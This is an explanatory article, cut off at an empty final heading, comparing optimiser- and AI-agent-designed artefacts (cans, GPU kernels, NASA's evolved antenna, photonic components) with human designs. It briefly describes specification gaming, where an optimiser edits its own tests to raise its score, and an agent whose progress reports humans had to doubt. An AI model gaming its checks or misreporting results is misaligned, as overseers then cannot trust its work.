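# Can an optimiser with a fixed goal design better artefacts than human engineers?

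## What does it mean for an optimiser to design something?

Design optimisation uses a search procedure, nearly always a computer program, to choose the shape, layout or code of an engineered thing. An engineer specifies what the thing must do and how to measure its performance. The procedure then tries many versions and keeps those that perform best. Numerical optimisation began in operations research, with problems such as pricing, scheduling and routing. The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) lists wings, structures, circuits and mechanisms among the things engineers now design with it. In the last few years, language models have come to be used alongside the older procedures, and the things designed this way now include computer programs and mathematical constructions.

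Such procedures have a mixed record of finding designs that human engineers missed. Some results have held up, and others turned out to be smaller when somebody checked them. Much of the disagreement is over what counted as the goal, what the procedure was free to change and who did the rest of the work.

The textbook contrasts design optimisation with the conventional process, in which an engineer analyses a first design, judges whether it is good enough and, if not, changes it using intuition, experience or a study of the trade-offs. In design optimisation, designs are compared only by numerical measures, and an algorithm makes the changes. People still have to state the problem, supply a starting design and decide whether the result is useful, which often takes more expertise than the conventional process.

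### A can of 330 ml

A drinks can is simple enough to work out in full. The *artefact*, the thing being designed, is a closed metal cylinder that holds 330 ml. The *search space*, the set of all designs the optimiser can propose, contains every cylinder with radius r and height h. (For an aircraft, the MIT course page *Introduction to Design Optimization* suggests varying wing span, number of engines and airfoil shape.) The *objective*, the quantity to maximise or minimise, is the area of metal. The 330 ml volume is a *constraint*, a condition that every acceptable design must meet.

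An *evaluator* is the program, simulator or measurement that checks a candidate and scores it; for the can, one line of arithmetic is enough. The objective, constraints and tests make up the *specification*, which somebody writes before the search and does not change during it. An *optimiser* is any process, from a ten-line algorithm to an AI agent, that proposes designs and uses the evaluator's scores to find better ones.

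Since πr²h must equal 330, the radius settles the height, and the surface depends on r alone:

S(r) = 2πr² + 660/r

The first term is the area of the two ends and the second is the area of the wall. The surface is smallest where the slope, 4πr − 660/r², is zero. That gives r³ = 330/2π, a radius of about 3.75 cm and a height equal to the diameter. This can needs about 264 cm² of metal, while an ordinary can of radius 3.3 cm needs about 268 cm². The ordinary can is the *baseline*, the existing design that a new one has to beat, and the optimiser's can uses 1.5% less metal. The 264 cm² figure is also a *bound*, a limit on how good a design can be, because no can that meets the specification uses less metal.

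Supermarket cans are often taller than the least-surface can, whose height is exactly twice its radius. *The shape of a can*, a web page based on a project in Stewart's *Calculus*, puts their height at 2 to about 3.8 times the radius. One possible reason is that metal in the ends costs more than metal in the wall. If, for illustration, it costs three times as much per unit area, the quantity to minimise becomes 6πr² + 660/r, and the ranking of cans changes.

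| Can | Radius (cm) | Height (cm) | Surface (cm²) | Cost if ends cost triple (1 cm² of wall = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.30 | 9.6 | 268 | 405 |
| Least surface | 3.75 | 7.5 | 264 | 441 |
| Least cost with dear ends | 2.60 | 15.6 | 297 | 381 |

The "optimal" can costs about 9% more than the ordinary one, although the search and the arithmetic were correct. Its 1.5% gain was real, but it depended on a specification that priced all metal alike. If the ends cost k times as much per unit area as the wall, the best height is 2k times the radius. The ordinary can's height is 2.9 times its radius, so it is optimal for a factory whose ends cost about one and a half times as much per unit area as its wall. A human design that seems worse than the optimiser's may be the best one for a specification that nobody wrote down.

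Other people have added other costs. A reader commenting on *outer space*, a page of the online mathematics magazine Plus, calculated that the best can is about 10% taller than it is wide if the factory cuts the round ends from flat sheet in the tightest hexagonal pattern and scrap is counted. In *The Optimal Can*, Campbell and Hanna added storage and distribution charges from an actual carrier and found that the can keeps its classical shape when those charges are low. Factories also benefit from making cans of several heights with the same diameter, because they don't have to change the machinery for the ends.

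### The search loop

Calculus gives the best dimensions for the can directly. Most artefacts have no formula to solve, so an optimiser has to work by trial. It proposes a design, scores it, keeps it if it is better, then varies it and repeats. Suppose it starts from the ordinary can and adds a millimetre to the radius each time. The surface falls from 268.4 cm² to 266.8, 265.5, 264.8 and then 264.4 at a radius of 3.7 cm. One more millimetre raises it by about 0.02 cm², so the optimiser discards that step and either stops or continues with smaller steps. This procedure is usually called hill climbing, even when the aim is to minimise something.

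Evolutionary search runs the same loop on a population of designs. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, write it in two operations. If P is the population with its scores and f is the evaluator, then

x_new = Vary(P), and P_next = Update(P, x_new, f(x_new))

Vary makes a new candidate out of old ones. Update stores it with its score and may discard weak candidates. Nearly every system in this field fits these two lines, and the systems differ mostly in Vary.

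Hill climbing works on the can because the surface has only one low point. Many problems have several. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network of 50 points that should have as many links as possible without containing any triangle or any loop of four. A hill climber starts from a random network, adds or removes one link at a time and stops when no single change helps. It has then reached a *local optimum*, a design better than all its near neighbours. The *global optimum* is the best design in the whole search space, and it may look quite different.

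It is hard to tell from an optimiser's results whether it has found a local optimum or the global one. Runs that stop at different points prove that the problem has more than one local optimum, but even a hundred runs that end at the same point only make a single optimum more likely. *Engineering Design Optimization* points out that this often matters less in engineering than it seems, because a local optimum that improves on the starting design is already useful. Human designs can also be local optima, so an optimiser that beats one has not necessarily found the best possible design.

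Optimisers also differ in how much information they get from each trial. Some receive only the score, while others also receive its gradient, which gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. In one of the textbook's examples, adding design variables raised the number of evaluations from 67 to 206 with gradients, and from 103 to over 32,000 without them.

### What does the scoring

For a physical artefact, the evaluator is usually a simulator, a program that uses the governing equations to calculate how a design would behave, such as how an antenna would radiate. With a simulator, the engineer doesn't have to build every candidate, but the scores are wrong wherever the simulator's model differs from the real device.

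For software, the evaluator can run the artefact itself. A common example is the GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Most large AI models are trained and run on these chips. Many different kernels compute the same result and differ mainly in speed, depending on how they divide the work and move data through the chip's memory. The evaluator checks a candidate's output against that of a trusted version, then times the candidate. In Chen, Ye and colleagues' system, a kernel that gives wrong output scores zero however fast it runs.

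Programs bring one complication that the can lacks, since they must cope with inputs that nobody has listed. Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Beginning of Heuristic Design*, use the travelling salesman problem as their running example. The artefact is a rule for picking the next city to visit, and its loss on a given map is the length of the resulting tour. The evaluator can only average that loss over n sample maps,

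L_sample = (1/n) × (loss on map 1 + … + loss on map n)

while the designer cares about the expected loss over every map the rule will ever meet. A long search can drive the sample figure down by fitting quirks of those n maps. The usual protection is a *held-out test*, a test or workload that the optimiser could not see while it searched.

### How much of the search the optimiser controls

We can define goal-directedness by an optimiser's behaviour, without making a claim about its inner life. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. The paper measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a given objective, at whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it chooses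 at random. For example, if a mouse can turn left or right and there is cheese on one side, it scores 0.69 for always going to the cheese, which is the maximum for a single two-way choice. It scores 0.19 if it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, and zero if it turns at random.

The maximum rises with the number and size of the decisions a system makes, because each decision is another chance to observe the pattern. We can therefore use it to grade optimisers. The hill climber on the can is perfectly predictable from its objective, but it decides only whether to keep or discard each change. More elaborate optimisers make more of the decisions that the search requires, without necessarily pursuing the objective any more firmly.

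The lowest degree of design is search by a fixed algorithm, such as hill climbing, a gradient method or a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines designs. A programmer sets every rule beforehand, and the algorithm uses knowledge of antennas or kernels only if the programmer built it in.

The next degree puts a learned proposer inside the loop. In most recent work this is a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write text, including program code, on request. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats a model with only that training as having no goal of its own, and notes that developers usually add goal-directedness later through instruction tuning and human feedback.

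In a search loop, the model does not need a goal of its own, because the evaluator and the selection rule encode the goal and the model only has to write plausible variants.

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, work this way. In the notation above, Vary becomes Generate(Sample(P)), where fixed code samples some good earlier programs and the model generates a new one from them. AlphaEvolve often evolves programs that search for a design rather than programs that state one. Each search program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and is scored on the best object it finds. Georgiev and colleagues did this because a call to a language model is slow and expensive, while one new search program can try millions of candidates with little computation. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a very simple version of the loop, in which a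 single Python script keeps only the best program so far, makes one model call per iteration and passes the results to an independent verifier.

At the highest degree, an agent plans its own experiments. An agent here is a language model with tools, able to run code, read the results and choose its next step over hours or days. Chen, Ye and colleagues hand the whole of Vary to such an agent, which reads earlier kernels and hardware manuals, edits, tests, diagnoses failures and tries again before it commits a new version. In their main run, the agent explored over 500 directions in seven days and committed 40 versions. The outer loop is still recognisably hill climbing, because a version enters the record only if it passes the correctness checks and at least matches the best score so far. A separate supervising mechanism redirects the agent when it stalls.

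*AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose the search strategy as well. The agent queries a database of everything tried so far, runs experiments and submits candidates to a server whose scoring it cannot interfere with. The argument for this freedom is that a stronger model can then improve the search itself, whereas under a fixed algorithm it can improve only the candidates. A drawback is that an agent with a long history becomes anchored to its earlier reasoning and more likely to get stuck at a local optimum, so the system periodically starts a fresh agent on the same database.

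Researchers call the tools, instructions and search procedure around a model its *harness*. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) removes nearly all of the specialised part of the harness. The prompt names an operation, asks for a kernel at least 1.2 times as fast as the existing one, forbids the agent to look at the existing code, and suggests how to set the numerical tolerance. The agent writes its own correctness checks and timing code, and the researchers test the finished kernel separately.

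### Why one artefact and a fixed specification

All these optimisers have simple goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by the complexity of their goals, from no goals, through a single unified goal, to unbounded complexity. On this scale, making a faster kernel or a lighter bracket is a single goal, even if an agent breaks the work into subgoals.

Keeping to narrow artefacts makes the comparison with human engineers possible, because the evaluator has to run thousands of times without human help and return a number that shows which of two designs is better. Engineers can write such an evaluator for a kernel. For a whole car, the right balance between weight, performance and manufacturing cost depends on what customers prefer, so two competent teams may disagree about the objective.

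The specification has to stay fixed because, as the can example showed, changing the price of the ends changes which design wins. If people change the tests partway through, a better score may come from the new tests or from what the people learned. An optimiser that can edit its own tests could also raise its score without improving the artefact. This is one form of *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the written specification in a way its author did not want. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a simple safeguard in which agents may change the kernel's code while the benchmark, data, settings and reference versions stay fixed.

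An optimiser's specification is fixed during each run, but people may rewrite it many times between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found subject experts spending many months uncovering hidden constraints and revising the scoring before the system reached valid solutions.

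## What counts as beating a human designer?

Even with a fixed specification, whether an optimiser has beaten human engineers depends on which of their designs it is compared with. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed GPU kernels written by an AI agent against kernels written by experts. In one test, the agent's kernel took about 99 microseconds. The expert kernel in use, which it was meant to replace, took 138, and the best kernel available, from NVIDIA's own library, took about 87. The agent's kernel was therefore 40% faster than the one in use, but ran at only 88% of the speed of NVIDIA's.

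### Five possible baselines

The easiest baseline to beat is what a competent engineer would produce in the time a normal project allows. Beating it can be worth a lot of money, but it doesn't show that the optimiser found anything experts had missed.

The product in use is an easier baseline to define, because anybody can measure it. But its makers may have stopped improving it once it was good enough, or given up some speed for features that the test ignores. The best published design is a stricter baseline. The best available design can be better still, because it may come from a company that sells the product without publishing how it works.

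None of these comparisons controls for effort. Oliaro and colleagues note that leading kernels take expert teams months for each new generation of chip. An optimiser run later can use the finished kernel as a benchmark and continue until its own kernel is better. To compare the methods themselves, we would have to give the human team and the optimiser the same specification, time, tools and information. Contests with a fixed time limit come closest to this. We can also compare a design with a physical limit to see how much it could still be improved.

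### Koza's criteria and the Humies

The best-known attempt to define a win comes from John Koza, who developed genetic programming, the use of genetic algorithms to evolve computer programs. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) lists 76 results that each meet at least one of his eight criteria for being "human-competitive". Several of the criteria require only that the result be as good as something a person once did. For example, the list includes a 1996 rediscovery of a filter circuit that George Campbell patented in 1917, and a soccer-playing program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs. It also includes stronger results, such as rules for tuning industrial controllers that outperformed two established sets of rules and received a US patent in 2005.

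The annual Humies awards apply this idea to results from evolutionary search. They began in 2004 with prizes funded by Koza, according to *Humies Awards*, a page by SIGEVO, the professional group that runs the contest. The prizes now total $10,000 a year. The judges used Koza's eight criteria until 2025, and in 2026 the organisers replaced them with four, of which an entry has to meet only one.

| Criterion since 2026 | What the old rules also accepted | Must the design be better than a human one? |
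|---|---|---|
| It would qualify today as a patentable new invention | A match for an invention patented in the past | No |
| A peer-reviewed journal publishes it as a new scientific result, however it was made | A match for a result that was new when first published | No |
| It is better than the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem of indisputable difficulty | A result equal to the latest human solution | Yes |
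| It wins a regulated competition against people or human-written programs | A result that held its own | Yes, under the contest's rules |

Campbell's filter and the mid-table soccer program would probably fail under the new rules. The 2027 Humies call also includes an "arms length" standard, which means the significance of a result can't rest on the opinion of the entrants, their institution or their close associates. Entrants must describe the method in enough detail to make independent reproduction credible, but nobody needs to have reproduced the result.

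To be patented, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person, but it does not have to outperform what already exists. A drinks can with a new kind of lid might get a patent even if it used more metal than every other can in the shop. The least-surface can uses less metal than the ordinary one, but it would hardly get a patent, since anyone with school calculus can find it. Patentability is a reasonable test of inventiveness and has the advantage of being judged by outsiders, but it does not measure performance.

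Recent winners show how much the label covers. According to the Humies' list of results, *Human-Competitive Awards 2004*, the 2025 silver award went to a system that uses a language model to write new optimisation algorithms, and one of the bronzes went to a method for focusing the electrical stimulation in cochlear implants. In 2026, one of the bronzes went to quantum search circuits that use hardware more efficiently, and the silver went to a study, based on fossil records, of how marine life changed around the Eocene-Oligocene boundary. There is no human-designed artefact for that study to beat, though it may be excellent science.

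The 2026 gold winner, *AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2023), does allow a direct comparison. It evolved short programs that approximate mathematical functions such as 2ˣ using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mathematicians have worked on such approximations for centuries, so the baselines are strong.

### When there is more than one objective

Real and colleagues wanted programs that use few operations and are also very accurate. These aims conflict, because more operations usually allow more accuracy, so there is no single number by which to rank the programs. The usual way to compare designs in this situation is *Pareto dominance*. Suppose that each design has several measures f₁, f₂ and so on, and that we want all of them to be small. Design a dominates design b if

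fᵢ(a) ≤ fᵢ(b) for every measure i, and fᵢ(a) < fᵢ(b) for at least one of them.

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the *Pareto front*.

Here is an invented example with three circuits. The scores in the last two columns are weighted averages of delay and area, each divided by the baseline's value. Lower is better for delay, area and the scores.

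| Circuit | Delay (ns) | Area (units) | Score, equal weights | Score, 80% on delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Circuit X | 8 | 130 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Circuit Y | 9 | 96 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Circuit Y dominates the baseline, so it wins whatever the weights are. Circuit X is faster but uses 30% more area. If w is the weight on delay, its score is 0.8w + 1.3(1 − w), which is below 1 only when w is above 0.6. A reported 10% win for X therefore depends on a weighting that favours speed, and the human engineers may have been working to a different one, as with the cans.

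A weighted score can also rule out good designs. Suppose a fourth circuit has a delay of 8.5 ns and an area of 124. None of the other three dominates it, but under every weighting either X or Y scores better. A customer with only 125 units of space would choose it because it is the fastest circuit that fits.

Some of the evolved programs pass the stricter test. For one Bessel function, a solution of a differential equation, Real and colleagues designed a baseline by hand that used nine operations and had an accuracy of 7.8, roughly the number of correct decimal places. The evolved program was better on both measures, with eight operations and an accuracy of 8.1. For 2ˣ, an evolved program with ten operations has a proven relative error below 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, making it more than a million times more accurate than any earlier approximation of the same length that Real and colleagues could find.

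For the error function, which is common in statistics, evolved programs were shorter than Padé approximants at low accuracy but did worse at high accuracy. Padé approximants are a classical method that uses a ratio of two polynomials.

These results also depend on what the objective counts. The ten-operation program contains three divisions, and the operation count treats a division like an addition, although division is the slowest of the four basic arithmetic operations on real hardware. When Real and colleagues wanted speed, they ran a separate search at lower precision that timed each program on an Intel processor. The winner was more than three times as fast as the best baseline on that processor, and at least 80% faster on the five other processor types they tried. Much of the gain came from code that the compiler happened to translate into machine instructions in an unusual way, which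 few engineers would have thought to look for.

### A lead that shrinks as the baseline improves

Oliaro and colleagues report their results against several baselines, so we can see how much the choice of baseline matters. Their agent, KernelSeek, wrote two kernels for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each piece of a text to the others. One was for NVIDIA's Hopper chips and the other for the next generation, Blackwell. These kernels were meant to replace the expert-written "upstream" kernels, FlashAttention-3 on Hopper and FlashAttention-4 on Blackwell.

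The test suite had 182 scenarios for each chip, with different input sizes, number formats and memory layouts. The Blackwell kernel could not run 28 of them, and FlashAttention-4 could not run some others, which left 124 for the comparison. The averages below are geometric means, the usual choice for ratios. If a kernel is twice as fast in one test and half as fast in another, its geometric mean is 1.00×, whereas an ordinary average would give 1.25×.

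| Compared with | Hopper: average speed | Hopper: at least as fast | Blackwell: average speed | Blackwell: at least as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream kernel | 1.16× | 135 of 182 | 1.46× | 98 of 124 |
| Fastest open-source kernel | 1.16× | 135 of 182 | 1.39× | 94 of 124 |
| Fastest available kernel | 1.10× | 121 of 182 | 1.07× | 63 of 124 |

On Blackwell, the agent's kernel has a 46% lead over the upstream kernel but only a 7% lead over the fastest available one, and it is slower than an existing kernel in about half of the scenarios. Most of the difference between the two leads comes from cuDNN, NVIDIA's own library, which is the fastest baseline in 92 of the 124 scenarios.

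The last row compares the agent's kernel with the fastest existing kernel for each scenario, which is a demanding standard because no single library is fastest in all of them. On Hopper, cuDNN averages 0.86 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 over the 145 scenarios it supports. The last row therefore shows about how much a user who can switch between libraries would gain from the agent's kernel, and a user who must pick one library would gain more.

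If we treat each scenario as a separate objective, neither the agent's kernels nor the upstream ones dominate. The average weights every scenario equally, however often it occurs in practice. On Blackwell, 28 of the scenarios are very short calls, where much of the measured time goes on preparing and launching the kernel. The agent's kernel averages 1.42× the speed of the fastest available one on these. If we leave them out, the published figures imply an average of about 0.98× on Blackwell, a slight loss. Removing the corresponding 31 scenarios on Hopper lowers the average from 1.10× to about 1.06×. Lower launch overhead helps anyone who makes many short calls, but it is a different achievement from computing attention faster. On shapes taken from production models, the averages are 1.08× on Hopper and 1.02× on Blackwell, though from only ten and eight scenarios respectively.

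The agent also had human help. People sent it 162 messages over 16 sessions, while it made about 11,500 tool calls. They wrote no kernel code, but they decided when to doubt its reports. Once, while the agent was tuning a part of the kernel that it had treated as the priority, somebody asked which configurations were bringing down the average. Several turned out to be still running on a very slow fallback, and within four hours the average rose from 0.44 to 0.96 times the speed of FlashAttention-3.

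An earlier agent from the same team ran without such guidance, although it had more tools and reference material. On a set of 26 configurations, it stalled at about half the speed of FlashAttention-3, while KernelSeek reached 1.13×. Each agent had only one run, and KernelSeek had already spent two days on a related kernel, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, KernelSeek's result is better described as a win for an agent with a skilled supervisor than for an agent alone.

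### New designs, rediscoveries and replication

An optimiser that rediscovers a published design has at most equalled the best published design. The rediscovery may still be better than what a typical engineer would produce. It is also evidence that the search works, provided that the optimiser had no access to the original. This is easy to check for the search by Real and colleagues, which started from empty programs and changed them at random, but much harder for a language model, whose training data may have included a description of the design.

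Many results are partly new and partly rediscovered. Koza reports that most of the evolved designs that duplicated the function of a patented invention did so in a new way that would not infringe the patent. The Blackwell kernel is also a mixture. On long inputs, it performs exactly the same matrix operations per block as FlashAttention-4, but takes 33% more clock cycles to do them. Some of its decisive gains came from changes outside the kernel, such as removing a data copy that took about 38 microseconds per call. By contrast, the ten-operation program for 2ˣ fits neither of the standard families for such programs, ratios of polynomials and continued fractions.

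Independent replication matters most where the result depends on the test set-up. Oliaro and colleagues repeated their Hopper measurements in four batches, and the averages agreed to within 0.3%. This rules out most random noise, but an error built into the test program would appear in all four batches. One of their kernels has a fast path that works only when blocks of stored data are adjacent in memory, and their test program always laid them out that way. With the fast path switched off, one long-context scenario fell from 1.01× to 0.77× and another from 0.90× to 0.78×. The team found and disclosed this, but a less careful team might not have, and an outside group with its own test program would probably have noticed.

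Outside tests can also reveal that a design is wrong. At one stage the agent's Hopper kernel was correct in all 40 of its scenarios. A supervisor's question then led the agent to try the upstream kernel's full set of tests. The Hopper kernel passed only 52 of 58, and some outputs were wrong by a factor of more than 100. The agent then fixed the faults. Other researchers have had to correct published speedups on KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks, after similar checks.

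A mathematical result is easier to confirm. Real and colleagues proved limits on the error of their best programs and released the scripts, so anyone can rerun the proofs without trusting the original measurements. They also compared the proven worst-case error of the evolved programs with an estimate from sampled points for the baselines, which favoured the baselines. But the proofs cover only the programs' accuracy. The claim that no earlier approximation of the same length does as well rests on a search of the literature, and an overlooked formula could disprove it.

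## Have optimisers produced better physical devices?

When an optimiser designs hardware, its scores nearly always come from a simulator, so building the device is a second test of the design. One early design that passed is a small bent-wire antenna that NASA launched in 2006.

### An evolved antenna for three satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing about 25 kg. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who designed the antenna, report that it had to weigh less than 165 g and fit inside a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide. Its gain had to be at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40° and 80° from the vertical axis, which means that its signal in those directions had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in all directions. The limits on reflection work out at about 0.8% of the power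 reaching the antenna at the transmitting frequency and 4% at the receiving frequency.

The team used genetic algorithms, a form of evolutionary search that imitates natural selection. The algorithm starts with a population of random designs, and those with better scores are more likely to become parents. It makes offspring by copying a parent with small random changes (mutation) or by combining parts of two parents (crossover), and the offspring replace weaker designs.

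The team wrote each antenna as a set of building instructions that mutation and crossover could change. The instruction *forward* adds a straight piece of wire of a given length. Three others, *rotate-x*, *rotate-y* and *rotate-z*, change the direction of the next piece. For example, "forward 1 cm, rotate-x 30°, forward 2 cm" makes a wire with one bend. A mutation might change the 30° to 35°, and crossover might replace the last piece with part of another antenna. The instructions formed a tree, so a wire could also branch. The program built one arm from these instructions, added three copies at 90° intervals and sent the whole antenna to the simulator. A second algorithm described each antenna as a list of numbers and did not allow branches.

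The score, or *fitness function*, multiplied three terms, and lower was better:

F = reflection × gain error × number of weak directions

The gain error measured, in steps of 5°, how far the gain fell short of its target. The last term counted the directions in which the gain was below the permitted minimum. The reflection term stopped rewarding improvement once reflection was comfortably within the limits, because the mission had no use for further improvement.

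The mission already had a human-designed antenna, a contractor's quadrifilar helix, which has four wires wound into a spiral. *An Evolved Antenna for Deployment on NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (2004) described the best antennas from both algorithms as comparable in performance to the contractor's. In a later journal paper, Hornby, Lohn and Linden wrote that both evolved antennas had outperformed the contractor's. Neither comparison is quite like for like, because the contractor had also aimed to meet an additional "desired" specification for high gain out to the sides of the satellite.

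While the first evolved antenna was going through flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of the vertical. Every design in the old search space had four identical arms, whose signals cancel straight up, so none could meet the new requirement. The engineers saw this from the symmetry and changed the search space to single-arm antennas. They also banned branches, which had been hard to build precisely.

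They rewrote the scoring as well. For most directions, the target was now 2 dBic and the floor 0 dBic. Each decibel short of the target added one penalty point, or three if it was below the floor, so a gain of 1 dBic added one point and a gain of −1 dBic added five. The engineers then weighted each direction by its importance. Because the satellites spin at about 40 revolutions a minute, they also replaced the count of weak directions with a measure of how evenly the antenna radiated all round. With these changes, they had a new antenna designed and prototyped within a month.

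NASA tested the evolved antenna in a chamber that absorbs radio echoes, confirmed that it met the requirements and launched it on 22 March 2006. According to Linden and colleagues, it was the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

They also measured pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite, since each satellite carried one on the top and one on the bottom. Two of the contractor's antennas achieved 38% efficiency, two evolved antennas achieved 93%, and one of each achieved 80%. The satellites flew with one of each, so 80% is the relevant figure for the mission. There is some doubt about that figure, because the radiation patterns published with these results are for a different evolved antenna from the one that flew. The saving in labour was smaller, with the evolved antenna taking about three person-months and the conventional one about five.

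The team could explain some of the evolved antenna's advantages. It needs no phasing circuit, the extra electronics that fed the wires of the contractor's antenna, and it sends a strong signal over a wider range of angles. But the team offered no theory of why its particular bends work, and thought an expert would probably not have drawn them.

### How two simulations give the gradient for every pixel

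A genetic algorithm uses only a score from each simulation. A score is enough to design a wire with a few bends, but a device that steers light on a chip may consist of thousands of pixels, each either filled with material or empty. In *inverse design*, a person specifies how a device should behave and a computer finds a shape that behaves that way. In photonics, the technology of guiding light on chips, inverse design usually relies on gradients, which the *adjoint method* calculates with little computation.

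Let pᵢ be the amount of material in pixel i. For light of one frequency, a simulator turns the laws of electromagnetism into a large set of linear equations,

A x = b

Here b is the incoming light, x is the field at every point in the device, and the matrix A depends on the pixels. The objective f(x) might be the power that reaches the correct exit. The obvious way to find the gradient is to simulate the device once, then change one pixel at a time and simulate the device again after each change. This takes n + 1 simulations for n pixels.

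The adjoint method avoids nearly all of them. If we change pixel i slightly, the incoming light stays the same, so the two sides of the equation can stay equal only if

(∂A/∂pᵢ) x + A (∂x/∂pᵢ) = 0, which gives ∂x/∂pᵢ = −A⁻¹ (∂A/∂pᵢ) x

Now let g be the list of numbers that tells us how f responds to a change in the field at each point. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂pᵢ = −gᵀ A⁻¹ (∂A/∂pᵢ) x

The expensive part is gᵀA⁻¹, and it is the same for every pixel. We can therefore calculate it once, by solving Aᵀ y = g, and use it everywhere:

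∂f/∂pᵢ = −yᵀ (∂A/∂pᵢ) x

Finding x takes one simulation and finding y takes another. In an optical device, y is essentially the field we would get by sending light backwards from the exit. Changing a pixel alters A only at that pixel, so each entry in the gradient is just the product of the forward and backward fields there, times a constant. (Real simulators use complex numbers, which adds a step but no simulations.)

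Suppose a device has 10,000 pixels and the optimiser improves it over 200 rounds. The adjoint method needs two simulations per round, or 400 in total, while changing the pixels one by one would need about two million. If the device handles two colours of light, the adjoint method needs two simulations per colour in each round.

A gradient is useful only if small changes are possible, so the optimiser at first lets pixels take values between full and empty. Later it pushes each pixel towards a material that a factory can make. The result is only a local optimum, but calculating performance limits for any device of that size would show how much improvement might still be possible.

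Structural engineers use the same mathematics in *topology optimisation*, a method for deciding where a structure should have material. Here b is the load, x is how far each point moves, and A describes the stiffness. If the objective is to reduce how far the load sags, g equals b, so the second simulation would repeat the first and only one is needed.

In an invented example of the method, a weight hangs from a ceiling on three equally thick steel bars, one vertical and one at 45° on each side. The gradient shows that a gram of steel in the vertical bar reduces the sag four times as much as a gram in a slanted one, so an optimiser moves steel to the vertical bar until the slanted bars disappear. With the same amount of steel, the weight now sags 55% less.

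This result is only theoretical, and it is easy to explain, since a straight bar is the most direct way to carry a straight pull. But a sideways push will make the weight swing, so the human design may meet a requirement that nobody wrote down, as with the cans.

### Photonic parts "500 times smaller"

Photonic chips contain small parts that sort light, for instance by sending different wavelengths to different exits. Piggott, Lu and colleagues used inverse design to make a grating that catches light from above and separates two wavelengths used in telecommunications, 1,300 and 1,550 nanometres (*Inverse design and implementation of a wavelength demultiplexing grating coupler*, 2014). According to *Inverse design of nanophotonic devices enabled by optimization algorithms and deep learning*, a 2025 review, conventional wavelength splitters use well-understood structures such as tiny rings.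 A ring is easier to understand than the irregular patch of pixels that inverse design can produce, but it usually takes up more of the chip.

In August 2026, Live Science reported in the headline of *'Beyond human intuition'* that AI had designed chip components "500 times smaller than what engineers could ever imagine". *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition*, a press release from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), was more restrained but still described all three new components as about 500 times smaller than conventional designs.

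The claim goes back to *Inverse-designed silicon nitride nanophotonics* by Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who designed the components with a gradient-based algorithm, then built and measured them. The paper reports a reduction of about 500 times only for mode splitters, which separate light by the shape of its beam. For wavelength splitters it reports about 50 to 300 times, as *Unlocking More Compact Photonic Components* in Optics and Photonics News correctly stated. Neither figure covers the third component, a mirror. The reductions are in area, so a part 500 times smaller is about 22 times shorter in each direction. The paper compares its components with "representative" devices that engineers have built from standard parts, which are much easier to beat than the smallest device engineers could imagine.

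A buyer would also care about more than size. Bi and colleagues measured how much light each part lost and how much ended up in the wrong exit (crosstalk). They give both in decibels, where −3 dB means about half the power and −10 dB means a tenth.

| Component | Area (µm²) | Simulated crosstalk | Measured crosstalk | Light passing through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small wavelength splitter | 25 | −8 dB in both channels | −7 dB and −3 dB | about 65% |
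| Large wavelength splitter | 64 | −13 dB at worst | −11 dB at worst | about 70% |
| Small mode splitter | 64 | −18 dB at best | −18 dB at best | about 63% |
| Large mode splitter | 150 | −17 dB at best | −17 dB at best | about 63% |

The smallest splitter performed worst. In one of its channels, crosstalk rose from −8 dB in simulation to −3 dB on the chip, which Bi and colleagues attribute to manufacturing defects such as imperfect sidewall angles and incompletely filled gaps. The larger wavelength splitter matched its simulation much more closely, although its channels are closer together. Extra area made the mode splitters more consistent. Crosstalk varied by 15 dB across the telecommunications band in the small one, but by only 1 dB in the large one.

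The size claim therefore applies to designs that give up some quality for a smaller area. The area ratios leave out crosstalk and lost light, so we can't tell from them whether the smaller splitters match or beat conventional ones on every measure. The reductions in area are still impressive for a chip that has to hold hundreds of parts. The work also extended inverse design to thick silicon nitride, which carries light with very little loss. According to Pascal Del'Haye, one of the project's leaders, parts made from it had until then been designed by hand.

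Engineers partly understand how these devices work. The simulations show light of each frequency taking its own path through the pattern without much scattering. But engineers have no simple rule that would let them draw the pattern themselves. Toby Bi, quoted by Harvard SEAS, said the structure is often "one no human would have drawn".

### Radio chips that nobody can explain

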